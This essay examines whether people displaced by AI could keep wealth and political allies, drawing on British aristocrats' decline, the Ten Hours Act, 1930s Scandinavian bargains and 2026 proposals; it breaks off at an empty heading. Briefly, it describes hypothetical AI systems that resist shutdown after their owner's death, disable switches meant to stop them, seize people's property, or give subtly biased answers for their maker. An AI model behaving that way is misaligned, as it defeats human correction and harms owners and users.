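For *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton searched for the official valuations, known as probates, of the estates of 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years, and found 3,074. On average, a peer left about £12 million in 2018 money. The median peer left more than £1 million in every decade.

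Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet peers' fortunes grew. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money into other investments, although the valuations do not list what each person owned. Fortunes began to shrink among peers who inherited their titles after the First World War, which followed the decline of the rich in general. The richest 1 percent held about 70 percent of British wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s.

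*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier study of probate records, found that peers' estates had returned to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the wider economy. Duvenaud's impression that industrialisation left aristocrats a little poorer in absolute terms is therefore doubtful, at least for peers. Owning the wrong kind of capital does not seem to have been their main problem.

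These figures make the old families look somewhat more successful than they were. New titles for rich businessmen hid part of the older peers' decline between the two world wars. Some of the peers without a valuation may have left too little to need one, though others kept their wealth in trusts or had estates in Scotland or Ireland. The squires are harder to judge. Bond and Morton cite Mark Rothery's study of 250 gentry families, which found no significant fall in their wealth between 1870 and 1935. That finding is hard to reconcile with Stone's account.

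Aristocrats lost their political power earlier and more completely. Elected councils took over the counties, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1920 and 80 percent by 1950. A Parliament of landowners would hardly have voted for such rates. Two world wars also pushed taxes up, and part of the fall in recorded wealth reflects better tax avoidance. Still, the order of events suggests that political power had been protecting aristocrats' property.

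British aristocrats at least kept what was left after tax. In 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished Russian landlords' ownership of land without compensation, and in 1945 the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany seized all estates larger than 100 hectares. A British duke did better than a Russian prince mainly because he lived under a different government, not because he invested more wisely.

*Dos Capital*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel, warns that AI systems might similarly seize people's property while respecting one another's. Owning shares would protect people only as long as the law upheld their ownership, as *Give AIs a stake in the future* also stresses.

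### Are shares easier to spread than land?

Many aristocrats could not easily sell their land, because family settlements kept it for the next heir. Parliament did not relax the rules until 1882. Today, someone with modest savings can buy a small part of hundreds of companies through an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list and buys shares in new ones as they join it.

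Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Many Americans will own some through the index funds in their retirement accounts, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026). The company is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects funds tracking that index to seek more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares. Parekh objects that these funds have to buy whatever the price.

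Index funds also miss a company's growth before it lists its shares. Suppose a company grows from $1 billion to $100 billion while it is private, then triples in value after listing. Investors who bought in at $1 billion make 300 times their money, while an index fund that buys at the listing makes three times. Aristocrats faced a similar problem when mill owners didn't need their money.

Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. They expect the share to keep rising because the value of a young technology company depends on secrets that small investors cannot assess. They gave Elon Musk's AI company xAI as one example of a firm that a retirement saver could not invest in directly, but it has since gone public as part of SpaceX.

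A company's early years still matter for wealth inequality. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026) estimate in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* that rich investors' unusually high returns on young companies explain 26 percent of the growth between 2010 and 2022 in the richest 0.5 percent's share of American wealth.

### Most people own very little

Unlike landed aristocrats, most people have no fortune to protect. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025. But the poorest half of households held only 1.1 percent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, down from about 21 percent in 2002, Federal Reserve figures show. That leaves about 87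 percent for the richest tenth.

At a return of 4 percent, the stocks owned by the poorest half of households would pay each household roughly $360 a year. The richest 1 percent had about $55 trillion, or 31.7 percent of all household wealth, in the third quarter of 2025, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*. Total household wealth was therefore about $174 trillion, including about $57 trillion in stocks. The poorest half's 1.1 percent of those stocks comes to about $9,000 per household. These holdings would have to become a hundred times as valuable to provide $36,000 a year at the same return. Workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, would help some households.

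Many people's main asset is their home. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is an especially poor investment for an automated economy, since nobody needs it to make robots or run computers. Most of its price comes from the building and from being near other people, not from the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A homeowner might therefore be no better protected than an aristocrat who owned wheat fields, unless a data-centre builder wanted the plot. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

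People in poor countries could have even less protection. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines that make their plentiful workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if machines replaced those workers, a country's relative income would depend mostly on how much capital it started with, unless it owned valuable natural resources.

### Would loyal AI agents solve the owner's problem?

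An aristocrat who invested in a railway had to trust directors who knew more than he did and had interests of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and AI agents that pursued only their owners' interests would remove it. If aristocrats with a tenth of the country's capital had also commanded a tenth of its engineers, managers and inventors, all devoted to making them richer, they would have founded many of the new firms themselves and earned the profits that instead went to mill owners.

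If developers can build such agents, people could keep much more of a growing economy than aristocrats did. But loyal agents would not help people who have nothing to invest, and an owner's share would depend on how much the owner spent. Trammell and Patel argue that even if everyone had the best AI adviser, those who saved most would eventually have some of the highest incomes. A family that lived on its returns would lose ground to an owner who reinvested everything, even if the family's agent managed its money perfectly.

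An AI system's loyalty could also outlast the person it serves. Barnett describes a system built to serve a billionaire. After the billionaire's death, it might keep pursuing what it thinks he would have wanted and resist anyone who tries to shut it down. If he lives but his values change, the system might treat him as a different person and keep serving his old values.

Mowshowitz doubts that people could make sound investment decisions in an economy full of minds more capable than theirs. A loyal agent could choose the investments, but its owner would still have to decide what they were for. If millions of people told their agents to maximise the return on their savings, the agents might follow those instructions by voting for companies to buy up housing and raise rents, including the rents their owners pay.

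In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud worries that an owner would become a "useless head of state" in a machine economy that no human understood. Loyal agents could reduce this danger by explaining what companies were doing and by helping small shareholders vote together, which most of them now find too much trouble. That would work only if people asked for explanations and were willing to act on them.

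Trammell and Ho consider a more direct form of control, in which each citizen would own particular machines and have a switch to redirect, shut down or destroy them. Owners could then do something like going on strike, which would restore some of the leverage that workers lose when machines replace them. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that destruction switches on critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. The switches would also be useless against an AI system that could disable them.

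### Was the aristocracy's decline a good thing?

Few people now regret that landowners lost control of Britain. Barnett gives two reasons why a peaceful decline in human influence might be equally acceptable. Many aristocrats did well as individuals, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and the interests of many other people in society mattered just as much. The argument does not cover a future in which AI systems kill people, steal their wealth or make the planet uninhabitable.

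The comparison holds only if AI systems have interests that matter morally. A mill worker's child who learned to read, or lived past the age of five, was better off. If AI systems have no experiences or interests, their growing share of the world's wealth benefits nobody.

Barnett thinks advanced AI systems probably will matter morally. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests to him that it serves a function and could arise in machines that do similar things. He is also inclined to think that a being with meaningful preferences counts morally even if it feels neither pleasure nor pain. But a machine might do what an animal does in a different way, without being conscious, and many people would deny that a preference matters if nobody feels anything when it is frustrated.

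AI systems would also have to be better off as a result. If they earned only subsistence wages, enough to cover their running costs, most of the gains might go to the owners of capital. Barnett sees nothing inherently wrong with AI systems earning such wages. But the aristocracy's decline looks good largely because British workers gained, and AI systems on subsistence wages might make no similar gains.

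British workers already existed and lived under a government they had no part in choosing, so gaining the vote corrected an injustice. AI systems will exist only because people decide to make them. They may then have claims on their makers, but that does not oblige people to create them. Philosophers disagree about whether creating new beings with good lives can make up for losses to people already alive.

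Even if AI systems did benefit, Barnett's comparison would hold only if people fared as well as the aristocrats did. Most of those aristocrats had large fortunes and a government that let them keep much of their wealth. A person with $9,000 in shares and no wages would be closer to a handloom weaver. The aristocracy's decline is also easy to approve of today because most people descend from those who gained by it. AI systems that came to dominate might approve of their own rise just as readily, whatever had happened to people.

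## Who would be left to take the side of the displaced?

People with no wages and few shares would need allies, as most displaced groups did. A new machine usually hurt only a small part of the population at a time, so those people rarely had enough votes or money to win alone. They also found it hard to organise. Rothstein (1992), in *Explaining Swedish Corporatism*, points out that a higher wage or price usually benefits people who never joined the group that won it, so everyone has a reason to leave the work and expense of organising to others. People who have just lost their income are the least able to meet that expense.

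Workers who got help often got it through a cross-class coalition, an alliance with people of another class whose interests partly overlapped with theirs. These allies usually wanted something in return.

### Landowners and the Ten Hours Act

By 1846 British law kept children under eight out of cotton mills, limited those under 13 to six and a half hours a day, and banned night work for women and for anyone under 18. Women and older teenagers could still work 12 hours a day, and campaigners wanted to reduce this to ten. Mills could not run without these workers, so supporters and opponents both expected the limit to shorten men's hours too.

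Few mill workers could vote, but they had an unusually varied group of supporters. Gash (1973), in *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*, lists Tory and Liberal campaigners, clergymen and several manufacturers. John Fielden, who sponsored the Ten Hours bill in 1847, owned cotton mills. Many bishops came to the House of Lords to support the bill.

In March 1844 the House of Commons rejected the government's 12-hour limit by 186 votes to 183, The Spectator reported. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, threatened to resign, and the House backed down. In 1846 it narrowly rejected a ten-hour bill. Peel argued that cutting two hours would be like a 15 percent income tax on workers, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. The free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden also opposed the bill.

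Weeks later, Peel split his party by repealing the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high to benefit landowners. He lost office. On 3 May 1847, the Commons passed the Ten Hours Bill by 151 votes to 88. The division list in Hansard shows that Benjamin Disraeli and Lord John Manners, who had defended the Corn Laws, voted for the bill, while Peel and his closest colleagues voted against it.

Karl Marx thought the landowners wanted revenge on the manufacturers who had campaigned to repeal the Corn Laws. He wrote in *Capital* that the workers had found allies in "the Tories panting for revenge". Friedrich Engels argued in *The Ten Hours' Bill* (1850) that landowners and other threatened groups supported the workers because a shorter working day would limit the manufacturers' wealth and power.

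Revenge cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commons had rejected the 12-hour limit two years before repeal. The 1847 vote also did not simply set land against industry, since the new Whig prime minister, Lord John Russell, voted for the bill and his chancellor voted against it. Some supporters had religious or moral reasons, and Russell said he wanted young women to have time for education and domestic life.

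Still, it was easier for landowners to be generous when manufacturers would bear most of the cost. In 1846 Cobden asked whether they would also support a law making farmers in Dorset, Wiltshire and Somerset pay their labourers 12 shillings a week, and predicted that they would suddenly invoke the laws of economics against it. One opponent warned country gentlemen in 1847 that the reform could cost them money too, since the land would have to support any workers who lost their jobs.

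Mill owners soon got around the new law by employing women and teenagers in relays, which kept the mills open from 5.30 in the morning until 8.30 at night. After more protests and several court cases, a compromise in 1850 set stricter opening hours but allowed a working day of ten and a half hours.

The act helped people whom the mills still needed. Parliament never gave the handloom weavers, whom the mills were displacing, the minimum wage they had asked for. In the 1847 debate, the minister Henry Labouchere used weavers as an argument against the bill. He read out a letter from an Ulster clergyman whose parishioners sat up weaving three nights a week and still could not feed their families. Labouchere said a mill would be a blessing to them even if they had to work 12 hours a day.

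### Workers and farmers in 1933

The worker-farmer bargains in Scandinavia were more equal, because each side had votes the other needed. By 1932 about 32 percent of insured Danish workers were unemployed. The value of farm production had halved in three years, and almost five times as many farmers were losing their property to creditors as in 1929. The Social Democratic government had a majority in the lower house of parliament but not in the upper house (Christiansen 2013, *The Kanslergade settlement*).

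In January 1933 Danish employers demanded a 20 percent pay cut and threatened to lock out their workers from 1 February. The government proposed a law to stop them. Venstre, the main farmers' party, offered to let the law pass if the government helped farmers. After 18 hours of talks in the prime minister's flat, the government and Venstre agreed to extend existing wage agreements for a year and ban strikes and lockouts. Farmers got a devaluation, which made their exports cheaper abroad, and relief from taxes and debts.

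Venstre also agreed to abstain on a welfare reform it disliked, so the government could pass it. Before the reform, poor people depended on the judgement of local officials and usually lost the right to vote when they accepted public assistance. The reform introduced fixed payments and let most recipients keep their vote.

The Social Democrats had a practical reason to want this. According to *Kanslergadeforliget, Socialreformen 1933 og de parlamentariske mellemregninger*, they probably realised that mass unemployment could cost them the next election if their own supporters lost the vote by claiming benefits. Venstre gave way to save farmers from ruin. The article expresses doubt that Danish democracy was in serious danger at the time, although people often remember the agreement as having rescued it.

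Sweden's Social Democrats and Farmers' League reached a similar agreement a few months later. It is usually described as a trade of farm subsidies for unemployment spending, but Rothstein argues that the two sides also protected each other's organisations. Trucks had recently allowed distant farmers to undercut those who lived near towns, and dairy associations relied on a new state fee to stop milk prices from collapsing. The Social Democrats agreed to keep the fee. In return, the state stopped sending unemployed people to workplaces that unions were boycotting and stopped paying them less than union wages. During the 1930s, union membership among industrial workers rose from 63 to 86 percent, and membership of farmers' cooperatives more than quadrupled.

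The farmers and workers who became allies in 1933 had recently been enemies. In 1914 about 30,000 people, many of them farmers, marched in Stockholm to support the king's power over the government, and two days later some 50,000 joined a workers' march against them. The Farmers' League grew out of the first march. *Reconsidering the Role of Farmer Politics in Swedish Democratization* (Bengtsson, 2019) describes how younger politicians in the League went behind their conservative leader's back to make the 1933 agreement.

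Shared hardship alone did not produce such alliances. Rothstein cites the political scientist Gregory Luebbert, who found that in Germany, Italy and Spain, labour movements organised farm workers against the farmers who employed them, and family farmers turned to fascists instead. Scandinavian workers and farmers were able to work together because each could get what they most wanted without taking it from the other. People displaced by AI might also trade support with groups that have different problems, but not if each group sees the other's income as a cost to itself.

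### When a divided elite helps outsiders

The Ten Hours Act suggests that outsiders can gain from quarrels among the powerful. Two theories use this idea to explain the extension of the vote, and fear of revolution plays a smaller role in both than in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that many wealthy voters could benefit from extending the vote to others. Suppose a town has 100 voters and £100 to spend. A politician can give 51 of them £1.96 each, or spend the money on a sewer worth £1.50 to every household. The 51 prefer the cash, and they are enough to win the election. If 1,000 people have the vote, the politician needs 501 of them, and the same £100 comes to only 20p each, so the sewer wins more votes.

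The original 100 voters could gain from this change. The cash was worth an average of £1 to each of them, and 49 got nothing, whereas the sewer is worth £1.50 to each of them. If nobody knows in advance who will get the cash, they should all prefer to widen the vote. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, politicians favour voters who might change sides, so the rest of the elite has reason to support reform.

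Britain's spending fits this explanation fairly well. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell after the reform of 1832. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have mattered too.

In the second theory, a newly rich group wants protection from the old elite. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, describe a country where landowners control the government and can take other people's income. As industry grows, its owners have more to lose and more money to spend on resisting, so landowners may prefer to share power with them. Ordinary people play no part in the basic model, although Ansell and Samuels extend it to full democracy.

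People displaced by AI can take little comfort from this theory. Before 1832 Manchester had no member of Parliament, so its manufacturers had good reason to demand political reform, and some of them sought popular support. The owners of AI companies already have votes, lawyers and access to ministers. They could quarrel with landowners or electricity companies without offering anything to people who had lost their jobs.

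Lizzeri and Persico's theory is more hopeful, but mainly about goods that rich people also need. Protection from a dangerous AI system is like a sewer, because it would be hard to protect the poor without also protecting the rich. An income for displaced workers is more like poor relief, so the rich may be less willing to support it.

### Who might keep their place for a while?

If AI displaced everyone, no outside group would be left to help. Before then, some people would still have work, property or authority. How long they would keep them is partly guesswork, but it would depend on different things for different groups.

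| Group | How long it might keep its place | What it could gain by helping | What it could lose by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | As long as courts protect property | Customers with money to spend | Part of its income, through taxes |
| Pensioners | As long as funds and governments can pay | New revenue for public pensions | Part of the public budget |
| Licensed professions | Until lawmakers relax the rules, perhaps years after AI can do the work | Support for keeping those rules | Exclusive privileges, in a wider settlement |
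| Manual trades | Until robots become capable and cheap | Fewer new competitors | Part of its wages, through taxes |
| Officials | Until governments trust AI to do their work | New programmes to run | Their posts, if they defy ministers |
| Soldiers | Until governments trust machines to use force | Security for their own families | Their careers or freedom, if they disobey |

Owners of capital would probably disagree about whether to help displaced workers. A supermarket chain needs customers with money, so it might support payments to these workers if somebody else paid most of the tax. A company that sells computing power to machines has less reason to care what households can afford.

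Pensioners have no jobs to lose, and they vote in large numbers. But a public pension often depends on other people's wages. American Social Security, for example, gets about nine-tenths of its income from payroll taxes. If wages fell, pensioners would have good reason to join displaced workers in demanding a tax on AI profits. Pensioners who live on private investments might oppose the tax, because it would reduce the value of their shares.

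Roofers and plumbers could benefit from helping office workers whom AI had displaced, because an accountant who receives a decent income has less need to retrain as a plumber and compete with them for customers. But tradespeople would pay part of the cost if the money came from taxes on wages, and some might resent supporting people who used to earn more than they did.

Lawyers, doctors and academics have more political influence than the weavers had. One commenter on an article in Transformer argues that AI threatens the professionals who shape policy and the news, so they are better able than the Luddites were to control how it spreads. That influence could help everyone, but professionals might also use it to protect only themselves. For example, a rule that a human doctor must sign every prescription would protect doctors' jobs but not receptionists' jobs.

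Officials and soldiers would be powerful allies despite their small numbers, as long as governments still needed them. But they might see little reason to take risks for anyone else.

### Why the order of displacement matters

Suppose a country has ten groups of workers with equal numbers of votes, and AI displaces one group a year. Displaced groups vote for a payment equal to half a normal income, and groups that still have work vote against it because they would have to pay. The vote is tied after five years, and the displaced have a majority only after a sixth group loses its work.

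By then, taxing wages would no longer be a practical way to pay for it:

| Groups displaced | Groups still working | Share of wages needed for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 percent |
| 3 | 7 | 21 percent |
| 4 | 6 | 33 percent |
| 5 | 5 | 50 percent |
| 6 | 4 | 75 percent |

With six groups displaced, the payments would cost as much as three groups earn, and only four groups would still be earning. Most of the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who would have had six years to gain wealth and influence.

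If AI displaced all ten groups at once, they would immediately form a majority, but they might have to wait several years for an election before they could vote. They would also have no outside allies, no wages to tax and no jobs to strike from. Universal displacement can therefore create a much larger coalition with fewer ways to act.

Foresight would help when displacement is gradual. If workers supported the payment once they expected to lose their jobs within two years, the fifth and sixth groups would join the first four, and a majority would form after the fourth loss. Uncertainty might help even more. If nobody knew which groups would lose their jobs first, all ten would have reason to agree on insurance before the first loss. The measures of exposure to AI that Lichtenberg describes disagree most about the jobs often considered at risk, and that disagreement could make workers more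 willing to insure one another.

So far AI seems to be affecting young people in exposed occupations first, and in the United States and France the clearest changes are in their hiring. They are a small part of the electorate, and people who were never hired have no former colleagues to organise with. The example is simpler than real politics, since parents may vote for their children's interests and many people support welfare programmes they don't expect to use. But it shows why a growing number of losers need not form a majority in time.

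### The alliances of 2026

Some alliances have formed before any large displacement. The economists' July 2026 statement, "We Must Act Now", brought together people who had disagreed publicly about AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped organise it, had been puzzled by Daron Acemoglu's low forecasts of AI's effects, but both signed it. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

The statement calls for economists, governments and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. It does not propose a tax, a payment or a law, which probably made it easier to sign. Signatories who agree that AI could displace many workers may still disagree about who should pay to help those workers.

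Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their employers still depend on them, which gives them more influence than most petitioners have. But AI is taking over much of their work, so they may not have that influence for long.

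Members of both parties in Congress have worked together on jobs and on safety. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Two months earlier, Hawley and another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed a federal programme to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers. Reporting layoffs would help the public see displacement coming, but it would not give anyone an income.

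Polls also suggest that a broad coalition is possible. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent, including large majorities of both parties' supporters, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. However, neither result shows that people would pay higher taxes or change their vote.

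#### Jobs and safety

Concern about jobs and concern about safety can lead to different policies. An AI system that always obeyed its owner could be safe in most respects and still replace millions of workers. Retraining those workers would not stop a dangerous system. The two concerns can even conflict. If every citizen received a share of AI profits, voters might want faster AI development while people worried about safety wanted it slowed.

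In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles argues that concerns about job displacement and extreme risk overlap if people who lose work eventually lose control over the resources they need to survive. She suggests keeping some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure for people, to preserve human power rather than to protect particular workers. She also sees possible allies in groups that already have little power, such as disabled people and those who struggle with technology. These groups have long needed ways to live well and be heard without depending on a job.

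Allies can support the same law for different reasons. Bishops, mill workers and resentful landowners had different hopes for the Ten Hours Act but could all support the same limit. A law that slowed the automation of AI research might similarly attract both people who feared for their jobs and people who feared losing control of AI, while a tax on AI profits might attract only the first group.

#### Opposition from the industry

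Mill owners warned Parliament that foreign competitors would benefit from a shorter working day. Labouchere pointed out that American and German manufacturers could still employ people for 12 hours a day. According to a letter read to the Commons in February 1847 and printed in Hansard, Scottish mill owners were threatening to cut the day to eight hours and wages by a third if the bill passed. British textile exports nevertheless grew strongly in the 1850s.

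AI companies and investors make a similar argument about China. In August 2025 several of them, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This political fund supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The argument about China could still be right even though the mill owners' prediction failed, because a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in cotton, and a country that slowed down alone might lose it.

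The industry is divided, as the mill owners were, and *Pacing the Frontier* came from its employees. But a company that supports safety rules may do so partly because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. One woollen manufacturer complained in 1847 that small firms could not buy the machinery needed to make up for shorter hours. Support from large firms could still help pass a law, but displaced workers would have to check whether the law did anything for them.

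### Could the displaced persuade those in power?

Good arguments sometimes win allies who have nothing to gain, but they rarely do so quickly. In the 1846 debate, the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay made a celebrated speech for shorter hours. Peel praised its language but voted against the bill. Russell at first objected to limiting women's hours, but a minister's evidence persuaded him to accept the principle in 1844, and he later helped to extend it.

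Talented advocates for the powerless used to be scarce, but so were talented flatterers. French aristocrats read Voltaire even though he mocked them, partly because few of their defenders were as witty. AI could give every politician an amusing, well-informed companion that agrees with them. It could also give a poor campaign group speeches as good as a rich company's. If a modest budget can make an argument as persuasive as possible, the rich may gain little by spending a hundred times more.

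In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 British adults. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a campaign that cared about the truth could be at a disadvantage. The participants were members of the public discussing political issues, so the results may not apply to a minister with expert advisers and a strong personal interest in the outcome.

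AI systems could also advocate for people, for example by helping them with claims and legal advice. But most of these systems would work for whoever paid for or controlled them. A landlord's system would argue with the tenant's, and the landlord could probably afford more attempts. An AI company could also train its models to favour its own interests, and this might be hard for users to notice if each answer was only slightly biased.

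Politicians may give less weight to individual appeals when AI makes them easy to produce. A member of Parliament who received 10,000 handwritten letters in the 1840s could assume that many people had taken some trouble over the issue. A campaign using AI can produce 10,000 different letters in minutes, and a politician may have another AI system summarise them. Displaced people would then have to demonstrate support for their cause in ways that are harder to fake, such as voting, meeting representatives in person or marching.

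## Could AI make displacement easier to cushion than it was before?

Displaced people will find it easier to win support if supporting them costs little, and AI could make it cost far less than it did in the past. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, and AI then takes over all the work. The share of output needed to pay everyone their old wage is:

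share needed = old wages ÷ new output

| Output after AI | Cost of replacing every wage at its old level | Cost of keeping people's old share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 1.5 times as large | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| 3 times as large | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 times as large | 6 percent | 60 percent |

Growth therefore makes it much cheaper to prevent absolute disempowerment, but it does nothing to reduce the cost of preventing relative disempowerment.

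Governments already spend on a similar scale. The OECD's *Social spending* estimates that public spending on pensions, health care, benefits and similar support averaged 20.5 percent of output in its member countries in 2022. If output tripled, replacing every wage would take about the same share of output. Existing programmes would take another 7 percent if they did not grow, for a total of 27 percent. European Union countries spent about that much on social protection in 2024, according to early estimates in EUbusiness' *Finland, France and Austria spend most on social benefits in the EU* (2025).

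But wages could disappear long before output triples. Tripling takes about 45 years at 2.5 percent annual growth, the fastest sustained rate Gordon found in any leading economy, and less than 12 years at 10 percent. If AI eliminated half of all wages, equal to 30 percent of the original output, while output rose by only a tenth, replacing them would cost 27 percent of the new output, on top of what governments spend now.

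Displacement is also harder to cushion when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year. If AI does her job for $500, the economy saves $49,500, which would cover almost all of her old salary without making anyone else poorer. If AI does it for $45,000, her employer still has a reason to replace her, but the $5,000 saved would cover only a tenth of her old salary.

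### Who got compensation in 1833

Governments have sometimes paid very large sums to people who lost from a reform. In August 1833 Parliament passed a law freeing more than 800,000 enslaved people in the British Empire and agreed to pay their owners £20 million. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes this as an unprecedented peacetime addition to the national debt. Financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore raised £15 million, and the government paid the rest in its own bonds. The total was about 40 percent of what the government spent that year, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020).

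The freed people received nothing. The law also made most of them keep working for their former owners without pay for several more years.

Hall, Draper and McClelland (2014) explain in the introduction to a book on British slave-ownership that slave-owners had enough influence to demand concessions in return for accepting abolition. The owners also had the legal argument that the state had sanctioned slavery, and Parliament accepted that taxpayers should therefore bear the cost of ending it.

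The same £20 million would have given each of the roughly 200,000 people still weaving by hand about £100, or several years' earnings. But the law did not regard a weaver's trade as property, and few weavers could vote.

If a government took over AI companies today, their shareholders would have a stronger legal claim to compensation than the workers AI had displaced, because most countries still don't treat a job as property, unlike shares.

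### What weavers did not have

Unlike the weavers, most people who might lose their work to AI can already vote and live in a welfare state. Welfare states took a long time to build. In the 17 countries for which the OECD has figures going back to 1960, public social spending grew from 7.9 percent of output that year to 17.9 percent in 2000.

Once these systems exist, governments can expand them quickly. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed workplaces in 2020, average social spending in OECD countries rose from 20 to 23 percent of output within a year. The United States began sending payments of up to $1,200 to most adults less than three weeks after passing the law that authorized them. Spending then fell almost as fast as it had risen. Voters and politicians expected most people to return to work, so the pandemic is weak evidence that governments would pay people permanently.

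Welfare states also depend heavily on taxing wages. A formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood gives the most that such taxes could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 percent, taxes on work could raise up to 46 percent of output. If the labour share fell to 10 percent, they could raise less than 10 percent, at a time when many more people needed help. Governments would have to move to other taxes first.

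Governments also have some warning, although that helps only if they act on it. In 1811 a House of Commons committee acknowledged the cotton weavers' distress but rejected intervention. Today, while total employment is still growing, people are already proposing ways to share AI's gains. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested a safety net that expands automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). For example, a law could trigger extra payments whenever unemployment passed 8 percent. Displaced people would then not have to win a new vote after losing much of their leverage.

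The choice of trigger would matter a great deal, because one based on unemployment could miss some of the people AI affects. So far, the clearest sign of AI's effect is that employers are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. A graduate who stays in education because nobody is hiring does not count as unemployed, and neither does a translator whose rates have halved.

#### Cheaper goods

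Payments would also go further if AI made things cheaper. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the cost of almost every service, and probably almost every good, would fall a long way at first. He thinks people might live comfortably for a long time even as they lose influence.

Suppose a household spends $3,000 a month, of which $1,000 is rent. If AI halves the price of everything except housing, the household can live as before on $2,000. If rent then doubles, it needs $3,000 again. Whether a fixed payment is enough therefore depends largely on the price of housing, energy and other things that AI cannot easily make more of. Governments could make each payment buy more by allowing more building.

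### Can AI help the people it displaces?

Weavers who lost their work to machines had no cheap source of expert advice. AI could teach a displaced worker a new trade, fill in forms, check a redundancy offer and explain how to appeal against a refused benefit claim. Trials of such help have had promising results, but few involved people who had lost their work to AI.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 14 percent more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled improved by about a third. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. A displaced shop worker might learn such a job in a third of the time. But everyone else could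 learn it faster too, which would tend to lower the pay, and an assistant that can suggest the right replies may soon be able to answer customers without an agent.

People can also learn less when AI does too much for them. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those who practised without it. But on a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

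AI can help people apply for jobs too. In a trial involving nearly half a million people on an online job market, those who got automated help with the writing in their CVs were 8 percent more likely to be hired. Part of the gain probably came at the expense of other applicants. If 100 people apply for ten jobs and all get the same help, 90 will still be turned down.

Claiming benefits is different, because one person's successful claim does not usually prevent another's. Many people never receive money they are entitled to, often because they do not know the rules or the forms are long. When American legal-aid workers tried AI tools in a field study, about nine in ten said the tools made them more productive. That is encouraging, but it reflects the workers' impressions, not whether their clients won more cases.

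Governments have had both good and bad experiences with automating decisions about who gets aid. In 2020 Togo needed to find its poorest people quickly but had no recent census, so it used machine learning on satellite images and mobile-phone records to decide who should get emergency cash. Researchers later found that this wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the alternatives the government had considered, which selected people mainly by where they lived.

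In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state seized wages and tax refunds from many of them, and some waited years to get their money back. The software was much cruder than today's AI, but better software would not by itself prevent a repeat, because a government that wanted to save money could use it to find reasons to refuse claims.

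Good advice also has limited use in negotiations. A warehouse worker can learn from an AI adviser that the law entitles him to a larger redundancy payment, and he may get it because a court would enforce it. The adviser can also help him make the best possible case for keeping his job. But if a robot can do the job for less, he has nothing to withhold that his employer needs, and the employer can accept his argument and still dismiss him.

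### How the 2026 proposals would raise the money

#### Token taxes

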